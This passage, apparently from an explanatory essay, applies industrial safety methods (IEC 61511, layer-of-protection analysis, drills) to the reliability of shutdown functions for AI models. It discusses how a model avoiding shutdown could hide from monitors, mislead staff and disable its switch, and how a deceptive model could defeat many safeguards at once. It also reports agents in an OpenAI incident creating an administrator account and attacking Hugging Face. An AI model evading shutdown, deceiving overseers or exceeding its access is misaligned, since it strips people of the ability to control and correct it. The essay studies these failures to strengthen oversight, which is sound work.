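Engineers can add probabilities when the values are small, but these are large enough to need the full calculation. The table shows what happens when the developer improves different parts.

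| Change | Monitoring misses | Staff fail to act in time | Switch fails | Whole function fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| Perfect switch | 50% | 10% | 0% | 55% |
| Better monitoring | 5% | 10% | 1% | 15% |
| Better monitoring and regular drills | 5% | 3% | 1% | 9% |

A perfect switch makes almost no difference. Only the last row reaches safety integrity level 1, the lowest in IEC 61511. The Norwegian platforms have the opposite problem, with reliable detectors and less reliable valves. If a law set a target for the whole AI shutdown function, better monitoring would count towards compliance. Interpretability would count too if it caught misbehaviour that other monitoring missed.

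Layer-of-protection analysis extends the requirement beyond the shutdown switch. If dangerous misbehaviour starts once a year and the target is one serious incident in 1,000 years, a switch that fails 55% of the time means the other layers must reduce risk by a factor of about 550. The developer couldn't meet the target by spending more on the switch, and would also need layers such as capability limits, which could make dangerous misbehaviour rarer or less harmful, and environment hardening, which could contain it.

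A shutdown function also has to act in time. IEC 61511 requires engineers to specify how quickly a shutdown must make the plant safe. OpenAI's shutdown function failed by this measure in July 2026, because staff had a switch but used it only after the attack on Hugging Face was over.

A numerical target could still shift effort from interpretability to catching staged misbehaviour, which is easier to measure. The regulator would have to check that the staged cases were varied and difficult enough to show where ordinary monitoring falls short.

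### Where the comparison breaks down

All the AI probabilities above are invented because nobody knows the real ones, but drills could provide some of them. If a shutdown function succeeds in 29 unannounced drills in a row, a regulator can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 10% of the time in situations like those drills. Showing a failure rate below 1% at the same confidence would take 299 consecutive successes. A major change to the model or the software around it could make the earlier results out of date. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that past failure data may not predict future risks as AI advances.

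Software also fails differently from a valve: it doesn't rust, but a design fault can recur whenever the same circumstances arise. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that engineers therefore rely on increasingly rigorous methods of building safety-critical software instead of measuring random failures, as they do for hardware. A hundred successful shutdowns in similar conditions may reveal little about a fault that appears only in unusual ones.

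The largest difference is that an AI model, unlike petrol, may interfere with its own safeguards. A model that acts to avoid shutdown could hide from the monitor, mislead the staff and disable the switch. The same behaviour would then create the emergency and make each layer of protection more likely to fail. A failure probability measured in ordinary drills could therefore be far too low for the cases that matter most.

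This makes shared failures especially dangerous. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the appeal of combining many safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If ten such techniques failed independently, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. But if a deceptive model could defeat all ten in one case out of 1,000, they would fail together ten million times as often.

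Developers can remove some shared causes of failure by keeping the monitor and the switch on separate machines, with credentials the model can't reach. OpenAI's agents created an administrator account in its research systems before responders began stopping them, so a switch that relied on those systems might not have been independent. People can also be a shared cause if the same on-call engineer judges the alert, operates the switch and confirms the model has stopped. HSE (2016) warned that layer-of-protection analysis is "not well suited to complex systems", partly because it is hard to show that an operator's tasks are independent.

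An AI regulator could deal with this uncertainty by limiting the credit for an off-switch, as IEC 61511 does for an ordinary control system. The switch and everything it depends on could together count for less than a tenfold reduction in risk until the developer had good evidence for a higher figure. If the target was a thousandfold reduction, the developer would have to reduce risk by a further factor of more than 100 through capability limits, environment hardening and other independent protection.
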